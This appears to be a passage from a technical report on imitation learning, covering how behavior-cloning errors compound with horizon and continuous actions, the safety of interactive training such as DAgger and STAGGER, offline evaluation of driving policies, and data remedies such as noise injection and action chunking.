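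Stochastic experts are harder to copy than deterministic ones. In the worst case, the performance gap between clone and expert shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of expert rollouts, and if rewards accrue at every step, n must grow with the square of the rollout length H to get a useful policy. This lower bound also applies to interactive methods.

### The simulated tests

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about horizon in two standard simulations. In Walker2d, a two-legged stick figure walks to the right, using six continuous values per time step to control its joints. In the Atari game Beamrider, the player chooses among nine discrete actions. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, with the randomness removed from their choices. Each learner started from random parameters but had the same network architecture as its expert, so it was able to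 represent the expert.

The experiments used horizons from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same. In Walker2d, the scaled gap between the expert and the clone hardly changed with the horizon. In Beamrider, it shrank somewhat as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer rollouts contain more examples. Because the scaling divides out the rollout length, a constant scaled gap still means that the total loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

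The gap rose with the horizon in two other tests, slightly in a grid-based driving game and clearly in a task where a small language model had to close open brackets in the right order. In both cases, a longer task also needed a more complicated expert, according to a rough measure based on the size of the network's parameters. The larger gap is therefore consistent with the theory, because log|Π| has to grow if the expert becomes more complicated.

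A learner that shares its expert's architecture and inputs is a favorable case. The dirt-track car described earlier used one camera, while its expert used satellite positioning, so there may be no camera policy that matches the expert everywhere. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of decisions, training that counts mismatches can have a gap of R·H·ε, which again grows quadratically with the horizon. With logarithmic loss the gap can stay independent of the horizon, but only if some policy in Π meets a stricter condition on how closely it matches the expert's whole rollouts.

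### A clone with tiny errors that drives away

When actions are continuous, a clone can be close to the expert at every recorded state and still be unstable. Let x be a car's sideways offset from the center of its lane, and suppose that

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t),

where u is the steering correction. With no steering, the offset shrinks by 10 percent per step. The expert applies u = −0.4x, so the offset is multiplied by 0.5 at each step. The clone has learned u = +0.2x, a slight push in the wrong direction, so under its control the offset is multiplied by 1.1.

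The two actions differ by 0.6x, so if the expert's data contain only offsets up to 0.01, the clone's action error on them is at most 0.006. The average error is smaller because the expert removes each offset quickly. In a 50-step expert rollout that starts at an offset of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is just under 0.001. An engineer who tests the clone on held-out expert data could reasonably call it accurate.

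When the clone drives from x = 0.01, the offset after t steps is 0.01 × 1.1ᵗ. It reaches 0.026 after 10 steps, 0.067 after 20 and 0.45 after 40, and it passes 1 at step 49, or after about five seconds at ten decisions per second. The expert would reduce the same initial offset to less than 0.0001 in seven steps.

If the clone's multiplier had been 0.95 instead of 1.1, its errors would have died away. For the finished drive, whether the clone and the car form a stable loop matters far more than the clone's average error on expert data. The engineer could check stability directly if the equation for the car were known, but otherwise may not be able to determine it from the held-out data.

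This example is easier than many real problems. A single accurate pair with x ≠ 0 gives the expert's rule exactly, so more careful training would fix the clone. In some other systems, the expert's data don't contain the information needed to fix it.

### Exponential error in stable systems

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies this situation. The learner sees n expert rollouts, doesn't know the system's equations and can't interact with it. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its action changes gradually with the state. The system is also stable in the strong sense that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.

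Even so, for some such systems every smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error in use of at least

a constant × min(1.05^H·εₙ, a fixed ceiling),

where εₙ is the action error, on the expert's own states, that a good learner can achieve with n rollouts. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for H = 100 and 17,000 for H = 200. The ceiling depends on how sharply the imitator's action may change with the state. The result also covers imitators that add random noise of a fixed kind to a smooth policy. It holds for every training method that uses only expert data, including offline reinforcement learning with known rewards.

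The proof relies on two possible worlds that look identical in the expert's data. The state has two coordinates, and near the origin the recorded rollouts show only movement along the second. There, the system and the expert behave in the same way in both worlds. Off that line they differ. With one choice of the paper's constants, a learner that copies the expert along the second coordinate, and responds to an offset in the first with a correction of a times the offset, multiplies that offset at each step by

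1.4 + a in world one, or −0.9 + a in world two.

The expert uses a = −1.4 in world one and a = 0.9 in world two, which removes the offset in a single step. The learner doesn't know which world it is in. Whatever value of a it chooses, the factors that multiply the offset at each step in the two worlds differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the offset grow by 15 percent per step in either world. Small errors in another part of the task, which is hard to learn exactly, create the initial offset.

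Both worlds are stable without a controller, so doing nothing would be safe. In world one, however, this stability depends on how the two coordinates influence each other, and copying the expert along the second coordinate removes that influence. The learner can't imitate the expert on the recorded states and also keep both worlds stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this type. As training went on, the clone's error on held-out expert data fell while its error when controlling the system rose, so a developer who picked the version with the lowest validation error would have ended up with one of the worst. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies because the system recovered from them unaided.

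Some of the more complicated policies avoided the exponential growth. In the simulations, these included policies that commit to several actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyzes action chunking together with adding noise to the expert's demonstrations.

### Unstable systems, and data that help

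Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some systems that are unstable when nobody controls them, any method limited to expert data can have an error of at least a constant times 2^H·εₙ, until the error reaches a fixed size. This holds even for complicated policies that are random, change abruptly or use their entire history. An error of one millionth that doubles at every step grows to about 1 in 20 steps, which is two seconds at ten decisions per second. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also derives a worst-case factor of 2^H for ordinary cloning.

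The unconditional result needs a state with many dimensions. With the constants in the proof, a horizon of 600 requires at least 57 dimensions. In one dimension, some policies can stop the error from growing. Suppose an offset is multiplied by either +2 or −2 at each step, and the learner doesn't know the sign. Any fixed proportional correction fails for one of the signs, but a policy that alternates between adding and subtracting twice the offset succeeds, because one of its first two actions cancels the offset exactly. A policy with memory can also work out the sign from the first movement. These methods fail with enough dimensions because there are too many unknown directions.

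Better data can remove the problem even for plain cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues call the expert's data "well-spread" if, after the first step, the states at each time step have a smooth probability density over a region, with little probability near its edge. The data then include small deviations in every direction. In the two-world example, some recorded rollouts would include an offset in the first coordinate, and the expert's response would show which world the data came from.

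With such data, if a smooth clone imitates a smooth expert that keeps the system stable, the clone's error in use is at most its error on expert data times a polynomial factor, plus a small term for the edge of the region. This bound requires the error on expert data to be small already. The factor grows in proportion to H and also contains 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step under the expert. The value of 1/(1 − ρ)² is 4 if the expert halves disturbances at each step, and 10,000 if it removes only 1 percent per step.

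An expert who drives well tends instead to produce data concentrated on a narrow path, as Pomerleau's human drivers did. Interactive training would also supply the missing information. In the two-world example, one accurate expert label at a state off the recorded line would distinguish the two experts. Without a simulator, someone has to bring the real system into a state that the expert avoids to get that label.

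### Why the two results don't conflict

Foster and colleagues assume that the clone can exactly match the expert's action most of the time, while Simchowitz and colleagues assume only that it can come close. Exact agreement is common when the actions are nine buttons but almost never happens when the action is a steering angle. The clone in the lane example disagrees with the expert at every offset except zero, so its error rate L is 1 and the classical bound is R·H, which is more than the car can lose. The later bound is also useless, because the chance of at least one departure from the expert's actions is 1.

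Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simple case, in which a learner estimates an unknown curve of limited slope from n exact points on it. The learner can get within about 1/n of the curve on average, yet the chance that its value at a new point is exactly right can be zero. This difficulty doesn't appear in the cloning theorem because the theorem assumes that Π is a limited set containing the expert. The set of all smooth steering rules is far too large for exact recovery.

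Rounding steering angles to a fixed set of values makes exact agreement possible again, but it adds a rounding error that can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, find that the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable under the expert and a small change in the state only slightly changes the probability of each rounded action. A deterministic policy with rounded actions breaks the second condition because it jumps from one value to the next. Cao and Xie also confirm that the ordinary kind of smoothness, in which the action itself changes gradually, still allows exponential growth.

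The exponential results describe worst cases. In Walker2d, which has continuous actions, the clones' errors did not grow exponentially over 500 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a particular clone will fail, but a low error on expert data isn't evidence that it won't fail.

### Experts who make mistakes

The theorems so far assume that the expert's recorded actions are the ones the learner should copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes the right action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner tries to perform as well as the expert would without the noise.

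In the worst case, the number of offline rollouts needed grows like (1 − η)^−H, which becomes a serious problem once the slip rate η exceeds about 1/H, where H is the horizon. The chance of a demonstration without slips falls at the same rate. About one 600-step demonstration in 400 is clean at a slip rate of 1 percent, and one in 23 trillion at 5 percent. If the expert instead labels states that the learner reaches, its slips spoil individual labels but don't push the rollout off course. When the noise is known, the number of interactive rollouts needed grows only with H². When it is unknown, the number need not grow with the horizon, provided that the expert without slips is deterministic, the slips are not too frequent and they don't fall too heavily on one wrong action.

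The last condition excludes consistent labeling errors, such as the drone pilot's habit of turning too far.

Sriraman and colleagues focused mainly on language models, where a student model learns to copy a teacher and each action is a piece of text. Their tests used sums of 31 numbers modulo 7 and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the teacher was noisy, training the student on its own text, scored by the teacher, worked much better than training it on the teacher's text. With little noise, the interactive method was only competitive. A wrong token in these tests does no damage, so interaction posed no safety risk.

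### Learners too small to copy the expert

A learner that is too simple to represent the expert's policy breaks the realizability assumption. This is common when a small onboard computer has to replace a controller that needs much more computation. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction can then help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Their learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, if two routes around an obstacle are equally good, the learner doesn't have to predict which one the expert will take.

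The OVI algorithm learns one time step at a time, asking the expert for actions along its own rollouts and never observing rewards. No offline method can succeed in general under the same assumption alone, because the amount of data it needs depends on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. Some offline methods based on value functions fail even with unlimited data.

In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave the expert a network 64 units wide and made the learner's network progressively narrower. The offline methods got 10 expert rollouts, the interactive ones got 10 rounds of expert queries, and each test was repeated with 50 random seeds. OVI scored higher than behavior cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, with the largest advantage when the learner was much smaller than the expert. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than these results.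 It allows a number of expert queries proportional to H⁵, which for H = 600 is about 78 trillion before any other factors, too large a number to use in planning a training run on a real machine.

Interaction doesn't help every limited learner. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies students that may be unable to match their teacher, again with a focus on language models. It measures error by reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the student often produces text that the teacher would rarely produce. If the teacher reveals its full probabilities, a suitable offline method can achieve the same optimal rate of learning as an interactive one. If the teacher reveals only the probability of the action taken, interactive learning can need substantially more data.

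They also show that DAgger-style training can settle on a bad policy when a good one is available. In their example, the bad policy often visits a state that the good policy would almost never reach, and the good policy does poorly there. Training on the bad policy's rollouts makes the good one look worse, so the learner keeps the bad one. Their corrected algorithm gives less weight to states that the policy being evaluated would rarely reach.

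These guarantees require the expert to give some probability to every action the clone might take. A deterministic expert gives zero probability to every action but one, so the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the clone takes any other. The guarantees therefore don't extend to a clone that steers at a slightly different angle from a deterministic expert, as in the lane example.

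## Does starting from an offline-trained policy remove the danger?

Behavior cloning never puts the learner in control during training, which is why people suggest it as a way around the risks of interactive training. A cloned policy is generally safer to start from than an untrained network. But starting interactive training from a clone, or deploying the clone with no interactive training at all, is safe only under conditions that are hard to check.

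### A clone compared with an untrained network

Before training, a neural network's parameters are random. If it steers a car then, its commands have nothing to do with the road, and the car may leave the road within seconds. A policy cloned from even a few recorded drives will usually follow the road in situations that resemble the recordings.

Starting from a clone also avoids wasting labels on the states an untrained policy reaches, so Kelly and colleagues started every method in their driving experiment from one. They trained it on 10,000 expert actions, then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

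A clone is not the safer choice on every system, however. Random actions beat every learned policy in the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues.

### Interactive training that begins from a clone

Starting from an offline-trained policy does not resolve the safety objections to DAgger, because DAgger normally starts from one already. Santana warns that the learned policy may still be unreliable in the early rounds. In Santana's example, a learner slightly misjudges a turn around an obstacle and ends up in a dead end that was not in the demonstrations.

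Kelly and colleagues raised their safety objections to DAgger in a paper where DAgger started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions. In their vehicle test, the policy trained only by cloning left the road six times.

A warm start also affects later rounds less than the first. Each retraining changes the policy, and a network that minimizes its average error over all the data may get worse in a situation it used to handle. The forest drone, for example, got worse at avoiding trees after its second round.

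### Using the clone with no interactive training

Purely offline training prevents the learner from making driving mistakes during training, but the cloned policy still has to drive alone at some point. Its first drive carries the same risk as the first drive of a DAgger learner that starts from the same policy and has full control of the same machine in the same conditions. The only difference is that an expert afterwards labels the states the DAgger learner visited.

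In practice, the clone often first drives in worse conditions than the interactive learner. An experimenter can run the learner on an empty track at low speed, with a safety driver ready to brake. If the clone doesn't drive on its own until deployment, it may be in traffic with nobody ready to take over. The developer can hold a supervised test first, but an unproven policy then controls a real machine, which is the risk offline training was supposed to avoid.

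Offline training can move failures from training to later use. The invented training program from earlier in the report caused an expected 3.7 failures in 100 training rollouts and produced a policy that fails in 0.5 percent of runs. Suppose that a clone trained with the same effort fails in 2 percent of runs. It causes no failures during training, but 1.5 more failures than the other policy in every 100 runs afterwards. After about 250 runs, the two approaches have caused the same number of failures, and from then on the clone is worse. If the clone also failed in only 0.5 percent of runs, offline training would be safer throughout. A developer therefore needs to know the clone's failure rate before letting it drive.

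### Why low error on recorded data is not enough

The usual check is to measure the clone's error on expert data held out from training. In this *open-loop* test, the policy proposes an action for each recorded observation, but the next observation comes from the recording regardless of that action. In a *closed-loop* test, run in a simulator or on a real machine, the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

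Errors can't accumulate in an open-loop test, as *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) points out. The policy may even propose a path that no real car could follow, for example because it would require too much acceleration. More recordings don't solve this, Ross and colleagues explain, because when the system's behavior is unknown and complex, the only way to sample the states that a policy reaches is to run it.

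A clone can also do well on recordings by repeating the previous command, a failure researchers call the copycat problem. Suppose its input includes the car's previous command, and the recordings show a driver waiting at a red light for 30 seconds. At ten decisions per second, a policy that repeats the previous command is right 299 times out of 300. In the recording, the driver eventually moves off and the policy follows one step later. When the policy controls the car, the previous command is its own, so the car never moves off.

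Codevilla, López and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that error on recorded data did not necessarily correlate with driving quality, and that two models with the same error could drive very differently. Better validation data and error measures improved the correlation.

Newer open-loop benchmarks score progress, comfort and collision risk as well as how closely a policy's path matches the expert's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The overall NAVSIM score ranked the methods in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

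NAVSIM's collision measure had a much weaker correlation, at 0.45. With only eight methods, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in four. Part of the mismatch arises because the closed-loop score penalizes slow driving, so a cautious method can lose points without hitting anything. Still, a developer who cares mainly about collisions would have little evidence that the open-loop collision score predicts them.

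A correlation across different methods is also weak evidence about which version of a single method to use. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of its driving model, all from after the tenth pass through the training data. Versions with better open-loop scores on the two collision-related measures tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. The paper suggests this is because its open-loop simulation replays the recorded movements of other road users, who therefore don't react to the car.

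### Running the clone silently beside the expert

A developer can also install the clone in a real car and let it compute actions while the expert drives. This adds almost no risk because the car never carries out the clone's actions. The test exposes the clone to current roads and weather through the sensors it will use. It also shows whether the onboard computer can run the clone fast enough, and it reveals situations missing from the training data.

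When the actions are discrete and the expert is deterministic, silent running can give strong evidence that a clone is safe to run. The chance of a drive without any disagreement is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, as in the proof for cloning with logarithmic loss. If a finished clone silently matches the expert throughout 1,000 new drives, we can be 95 percent confident that, once in control, it will depart from the expert in at most 0.3 percent of similar drives.

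If the clone disagrees with the expert, silent running can't show whether the clone's action would have caused a slight wobble or a crash, because the car carries out the expert's action instead.

This limitation is serious for steering angles, because the policy and the expert almost always disagree at least a little. The unstable clone in the earlier lane example would look accurate in a silent test, because the expert would keep the offset small.

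### What an interactive label is worth

If offline tests can't establish that a clone is safe, the developer may want to add some interactive training. How much this helps depends partly on how one measures the expert's labeling effort. Li and Zhang count labeled states rather than complete rollouts, since an expert correcting a learner doesn't have to label every state in a rollout.

Their STAGGER algorithm is a version of DAgger that asks for one label at a time. In each round, the current policy completes a rollout, the algorithm picks one state from it at random, and the expert gives the correct action for that state. The algorithm then updates the policy and starts a new rollout. At the end, it picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the set of policies Π from which the learner chooses, then with probability at least 1 −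 δ

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μH·(log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/N,

where N is the number of labels. Cloning from the same number of labeled states has a limit of about RH·log|Π|/N, where R is the most reward that a rollout can earn. Apart from constants, STAGGER's limit is smaller by a factor of R/μ. On the wide road described earlier, R was 600 and the recoverability μ was 5, so an interactive label could cost up to about 120 times as much as an ordinary one before the advantage disappeared. On the road beside a cliff, there is again no advantage.

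STAGGER saves labels by running the learner much more. For a one-minute drive, 1,200 labels require 1,200 rollouts, or up to 20 hours of driving by partly trained policies. An expert can record 1,200 labeled states in two minutes. Li and Zhang state that they assume no penalty for running the learner, so their comparison leaves out any damage it does. They mention earlier work that labeled batches of states, for example 50 per rollout, with comparable results, which would reduce the 1,200 rollouts to 24.

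Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots that walk, run or hop, with 1,000 decisions per rollout. It often needed far fewer labels than behavior cloning, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many. The advantage was smaller for the two easier robots, Ant and Hopper. All four robots have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A variant in which the expert labeled every state in each rollout often did worse than behavior cloning, because the expert had to label the uninformative states that early policies reached. The problem was smaller on two tasks, where the simulator ended a rollout as soon as the robot failed. On a real robot, a fall would also end the rollout, but somebody would have to pick the robot up and perhaps repair it.

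### A warm start on a cliff

WARM-STAGGER gives STAGGER a warm start by first discarding every policy that contradicts any of the expert's recorded actions, then running STAGGER on those that remain. Li and Zhang prove that its performance guarantee is not much worse than the better of the guarantees for cloning from the recorded data and for using only the interactive labels. They also construct an example in which the combination is far better than either.

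In the example, an expert moves along the edge of a cliff. In each state on the edge, one action is right and any other sends the agent over the cliff, from which it can't return. Occasionally the agent ends up on a safe slope. From there the right action leads back to the edge, while a wrong one leads to a rest area. The agent can leave the rest area, but the expert never goes there, so it never demonstrates how.

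A cloned policy gets stuck in the rest area unless the demonstrations cover almost the whole slope. STAGGER without demonstrations has what the paper calls a cold-start problem: its early policies keep falling off the cliff, so it learns about the edge very slowly. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a few interactive labels. With S states and a horizon of H, it can match the expert using roughly S/H demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and a fixed number of interactive labels. Cloning alone can still perform badly with a number of demonstrations proportional to S, as can STAGGER alone with a number of labels proportional to H·S.

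Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states, 100 decisions per rollout and an 8 percent chance of moving from the edge to the slope at each step. With 800 recorded state-action pairs, WARM-STAGGER used its labels much more efficiently than either alternative. With 200 pairs, it still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope reliably. With 3,200 pairs, it improved immediately and explored the slope without falling.

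A rough calculation shows how much the number of demonstrations matters for safety here. Assume that each step along the edge leads to a random edge state, and that the learner always falls in an edge state it has not seen. If u is the fraction of edge states missing from the demonstrations, a learner that starts on the edge falls before it reaches the slope with probability

u/(u + 0.08(1 − u)).

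A warm start can save many labels and still be too small to be safe. With 200 recorded pairs, u is about 40 percent, and the learner falls in about 89 percent of its first rollouts. With 800 pairs, u is only 2.4 percent, but the learner still falls about 24 percent of the time. With 3,200 pairs, it almost never falls.

The tests on simulated robots measured only the cost of labels. For each robot, between one-eighth and one-half of the labels came from demonstrations. When both kinds of label cost the same, WARM-STAGGER performed about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When an interactive label cost twice as much, WARM-STAGGER did better than either method alone on all four tasks if the share of demonstrations was well chosen.

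### A clone that stops when its data run out

A cloned policy might also detect when its training data no longer determine the right action, and stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this in *Learning When to Stop* for a policy that moves to an environment with different dynamics, such as a driving policy trained on dry roads and then used in snow. The learner has complete expert demonstrations from the training environment. From the new environment, it has only recordings of the states that the same expert reached, without the expert's actions, such as dashcam footage from another city.

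The SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every policy that matches all the demonstrations. One of these becomes the clone, and a small group of the others become *validators*. While the clone is in control, the validators compute their own actions in the states it reaches. The clone stops at the first disagreement, because policies that fit the demonstrations equally well now choose different actions.

At least one validator has to disagree with the clone before the clone departs from the expert, although nobody knows in advance which of the remaining policies is the expert's. The proof starts with K validators and one more policy drawn at random from the same pool. The chance that the extra policy disagrees with the clone before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1), so with 19 validators it is at most 5 percent. Goel and colleagues then use a result from game theory to show that some random way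 of choosing the validators works about as well against every policy in the pool, including the expert's.

The resulting guarantee is that the clone rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new environment its expected cost before stopping is not much higher than the expert's over the same period. With n demonstrations and n recordings, the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a fraction of the largest possible cost) both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n). Rollout length doesn't appear separately in either bound.

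The theorem's constants are large. For a million candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, one reasonable setting needs about 155,000 demonstrations and the same number of recordings. The theorem then guarantees that the clone stops in at most 5 percent of rollouts in the training environment, and that its extra cost in the new environment is at most 17.5 percent of the largest possible cost.

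This version of the guarantee also holds only if the expert is deterministic and is one of the candidate policies. When no candidate matches the expert exactly, the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. The guarantee limits how often the clone stops in the new environment only if the change in dynamics is also limited. Stopping at the first disagreement is impractical for steering angles, which almost never match exactly. For stochastic policies, a second version of the algorithm adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold.

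Stopping is not always safe either. The basic guarantee counts only costs before the stop, so it does not cover what happens to a car after it halts in a fast lane. Goel and colleagues also analyze a version in which the expert takes over when the clone stops, and compare the cost of the whole rollout with the expert's. This rules out a clone that often drives into a position the expert cannot recover from and then hands over, but it assumes that the expert is available and takes over immediately.

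They tested the handover version in a simulated spacecraft landing. The 30 demonstrations came from windless landings, and the 30 recordings without actions came from landings with a sideways wind. They chose three validators using a simpler method than the one in the proof. Over 20 trials, a suitable threshold produced very few handovers without wind and many more with it. When they raised the threshold, handovers became rarer and the total cost approached that of the clone flying alone. The handover version's lower cost therefore depended on an expert who could land the craft in the wind.

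### When a warm start is enough

A warm start can make interactive training safe if the demonstrations cover every state in which a single wrong action does lasting damage. In the cliff example, the learner must have learned the correct actions along the whole edge before its first rollout, but it can safely practice on the slope. Retraining must also preserve the correct actions at the edge. The theoretical version of WARM-STAGGER excludes any policy that contradicts a demonstration, but a network trained to minimize average error can get worse at the edge while it improves elsewhere.

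The learner must also practice in the same conditions as the expert's demonstrations, and its small errors must not grow quickly. For discrete actions, if the learner's predictions match the expert's actions over a long run while the expert is in control, that is good evidence that the learner will rarely depart from the expert's choices. For continuous actions, the developer needs to know that the learner keeps the system stable, or to have demonstrations that include small deviations in every direction.

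These conditions matter less when failures do little harm. An experimenter whose robot pushes light blocks around a table can start from a cloned policy to save time. On a public road, a developer has no practical way to check that the demonstrations cover every state in which a mistake is irreversible. A warm start can lead to fewer bad rollouts there, but the learner still needs a supervisor or a separate controller that can override it.

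## Can recovery be learned without running the learner on the real system?

DAgger's most useful data show the expert recovering from errors like the learner's. An experimenter can collect similar data without giving a partly trained policy control of a real machine. A computer can add errors to the expert's actions so that the expert has to correct them, or the learner can make its mistakes in a simulator. Some methods instead use old recordings of unwanted behavior, but these teach a learner more about what to avoid than about how to recover.

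### Adding noise to the expert's actions

Suppose the expert wants to steer straight, but a computer turns the wheels two degrees to the left. The car drifts left, and the expert steers right to bring it back. If the log stores the actions the expert intended, it now contains an example of recovery from a small drift, recorded without the learner driving.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, developed a version of this method in which the noise resembles the learner's own errors. After a few demonstrations, supervised learning produces a policy. The computer then compares the policy's action with the expert's intended action at each recorded state x and averages the result:

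Σ̂ = average of (π̂(x) − π*(x))(π̂(x) − π*(x))ᵀ

In the next demonstrations, the computer adds random noise with covariance Σ̂, or a multiple of it, to the expert's actions. It can repeat the process as the policy improves. With one control, Σ̂ is the mean squared error, so if the policy's steering typically differs from the expert's by 2 degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. With several controls, Σ̂ also captures errors that occur together, such as turning too little while going too fast.

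The policy's error on the expert's states usually understates its error when it drives, because errors compound. The experimenter can therefore increase the noise. For example, tripling the variance Σ̂ raises the standard deviation from 2 degrees to about 3.5. The ideal amount depends on how the finished policy will drive, which nobody knows during data collection.

The paper's theory gives little help with this choice. It proves that an upper bound on distribution shift is finite with noise but infinite for ordinary cloning. A finite bound can still be too large to be useful, and the proof assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves.

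In four simulated movement tasks with an algorithmic expert, DART's policies performed as well as DAgger's. During data collection in the most complicated task, humanoid walking, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 percent less than the expert. Part of this gap may exist because DAgger started with one expert demonstration in this task and DART started with 50.

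Laskey and colleagues also tested the method on a real Toyota robot that had to push objects aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more for each method. Policies trained by behavior cloning succeeded in 49 percent of trials, compared with 79 percent when the computer added noise with three times the measured covariance. Success fell to 72 percent with six times the covariance, perhaps because the noise made the robot too hard for people to control. The robot experiment did not include DAgger, so it does not show whether running the learner would have worked better.

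### What fixed noise can guarantee

Matching the noise to the learner may be unnecessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyzes random noise of a fixed maximum size σ, with no preferred direction. The computer adds it in half of the demonstrations and leaves the other half undisturbed. If the training data include both halves, then

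error in use ≤ C · (H/σ²) · error on the recorded data,

where H is the horizon and C depends on the system. Both errors add up squared differences over a rollout. The result requires that disturbances fade exponentially under the expert's control, and that the system and both policies respond smoothly to small changes. The noise must also stay below a limit set by that smoothness.

Under these conditions the error grows at most in proportion to the horizon, even if the system is unstable when nobody controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that exponential growth can be unavoidable in such systems, but their result covers only data from an undisturbed expert, which lack the off-path states that noise adds.

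Noise doesn't have to push the system equally in every direction, because it affects the system through its actions, as the learner's errors do. If the system amplifies small action errors in some direction, it also amplifies the noise in that direction, so the recordings contain more examples of recovery where the learner most needs them.

The undisturbed demonstrations are necessary because noise can shift the expert's average path. A learner trained only on disturbed runs may never see the exact path it should follow, and more such runs won't necessarily fix this. The log must also store the expert's intended actions. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the same noise level improved performance when the learner copied the intended actions but ruined it when the learner copied the disturbed ones.

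HalfCheetah policies trained with suitable noise did about as well as those trained by DAgger or DART. On the humanoid, this simple method was more reliable than either. But Laskey and colleagues found that noise of equal size in every direction worked badly. They used a standard deviation of 1 for every control, while the strongest setting described for HalfCheetah in the later paper moved each control by about 0.4. The size of the noise may explain much of the disagreement.

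The smoothness assumption excludes some of the experts engineers most want to copy, such as predictive controllers that switch abruptly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

### Executing several actions without feedback

Action chunking can avoid exponential error growth without any disturbed demonstrations. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before the next observation. This can help when the policy reacts wrongly to small errors, though one might expect less frequent observation to make control worse.

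In the earlier lane example, the car's offset x shrinks by 10 percent per step on its own, but the clone's steering, u = +0.2x, makes it grow by 10 percent instead. Now suppose the clone plans several actions at once and expects the offset to halve at each step, as it does in the expert's recordings. From an offset x, it plans the actions 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on. After ℓ of these actions, the real offset has been multiplied by

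1.5 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.5 × 0.5^ℓ.

This factor is 1.1 for one action, 0.95 for four and 0.52 for ten. Over 50 steps, an offset of 0.01 grows to 1.17 if the clone observes the car at every step, but shrinks to 0.0004 if it observes only every tenth step. The second clone's actions are still wrong, but it reacts to the offset less often, and the car's natural stability shrinks the offset between observations.

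*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves a general version of this result. If the system is stable without feedback and the action chunks are long enough, the policy's error when it runs is at most a constant times its error on expert data, however long the rollout is. The planned actions must also come from a policy that would be stable under some model of the system, although that model can be wrong. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

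Executing a chunk of actions without new observations is dangerous when the system is not naturally stable. If the system doubles every offset at each step, an error in the first action of a ten-action chunk grows 512-fold before the policy receives its next observation. Action chunking performed disastrously in HalfCheetah, which is unstable without feedback.

Robot arms are often better suited to executing chunks of actions without feedback to the policy. The policy chooses a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and corrects small disturbances, so the policy is steering a system that is already stable. In a simulated task where an arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks sharply increased the success rate. Predicting long sequences but executing only one action at a time did not bring the same benefit, so the improvement came mainly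 from acting without feedback. A car that acts this way for ten decisions also goes a second without responding to the road, which could be fatal if a pedestrian steps out.

### Calibrating the noise offline

Experts can give demonstrations more easily when the controls behave normally. In September 2026, Wang and Kantor proposed recording an undisturbed expert and adding the noise afterwards. Their *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* uses a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps to produce actions.

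At points along each recording, the computer compares the policy's predicted actions with what the expert did next. This gives the shape of the noise, as in DART. To find its size, the computer runs the policy in a simulator while pulling it toward the expert's recorded path. Without that pull, the policy might take a different but equally good route around an obstacle, and the method would count the whole difference as error. The computer repeats the run with different strengths of pull, measures how far from the path the policy settles, and estimates how far it would settle with no pull.

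The computer then moves recorded arm positions by random amounts of this size and calculates smooth motions back to the expert's path. These motions become new training examples without further work by the expert. Like Pomerleau's shifted road images, this method requires that a simple rule can calculate the correction. Here the actions are target joint positions, so a short path back is easy to compute.

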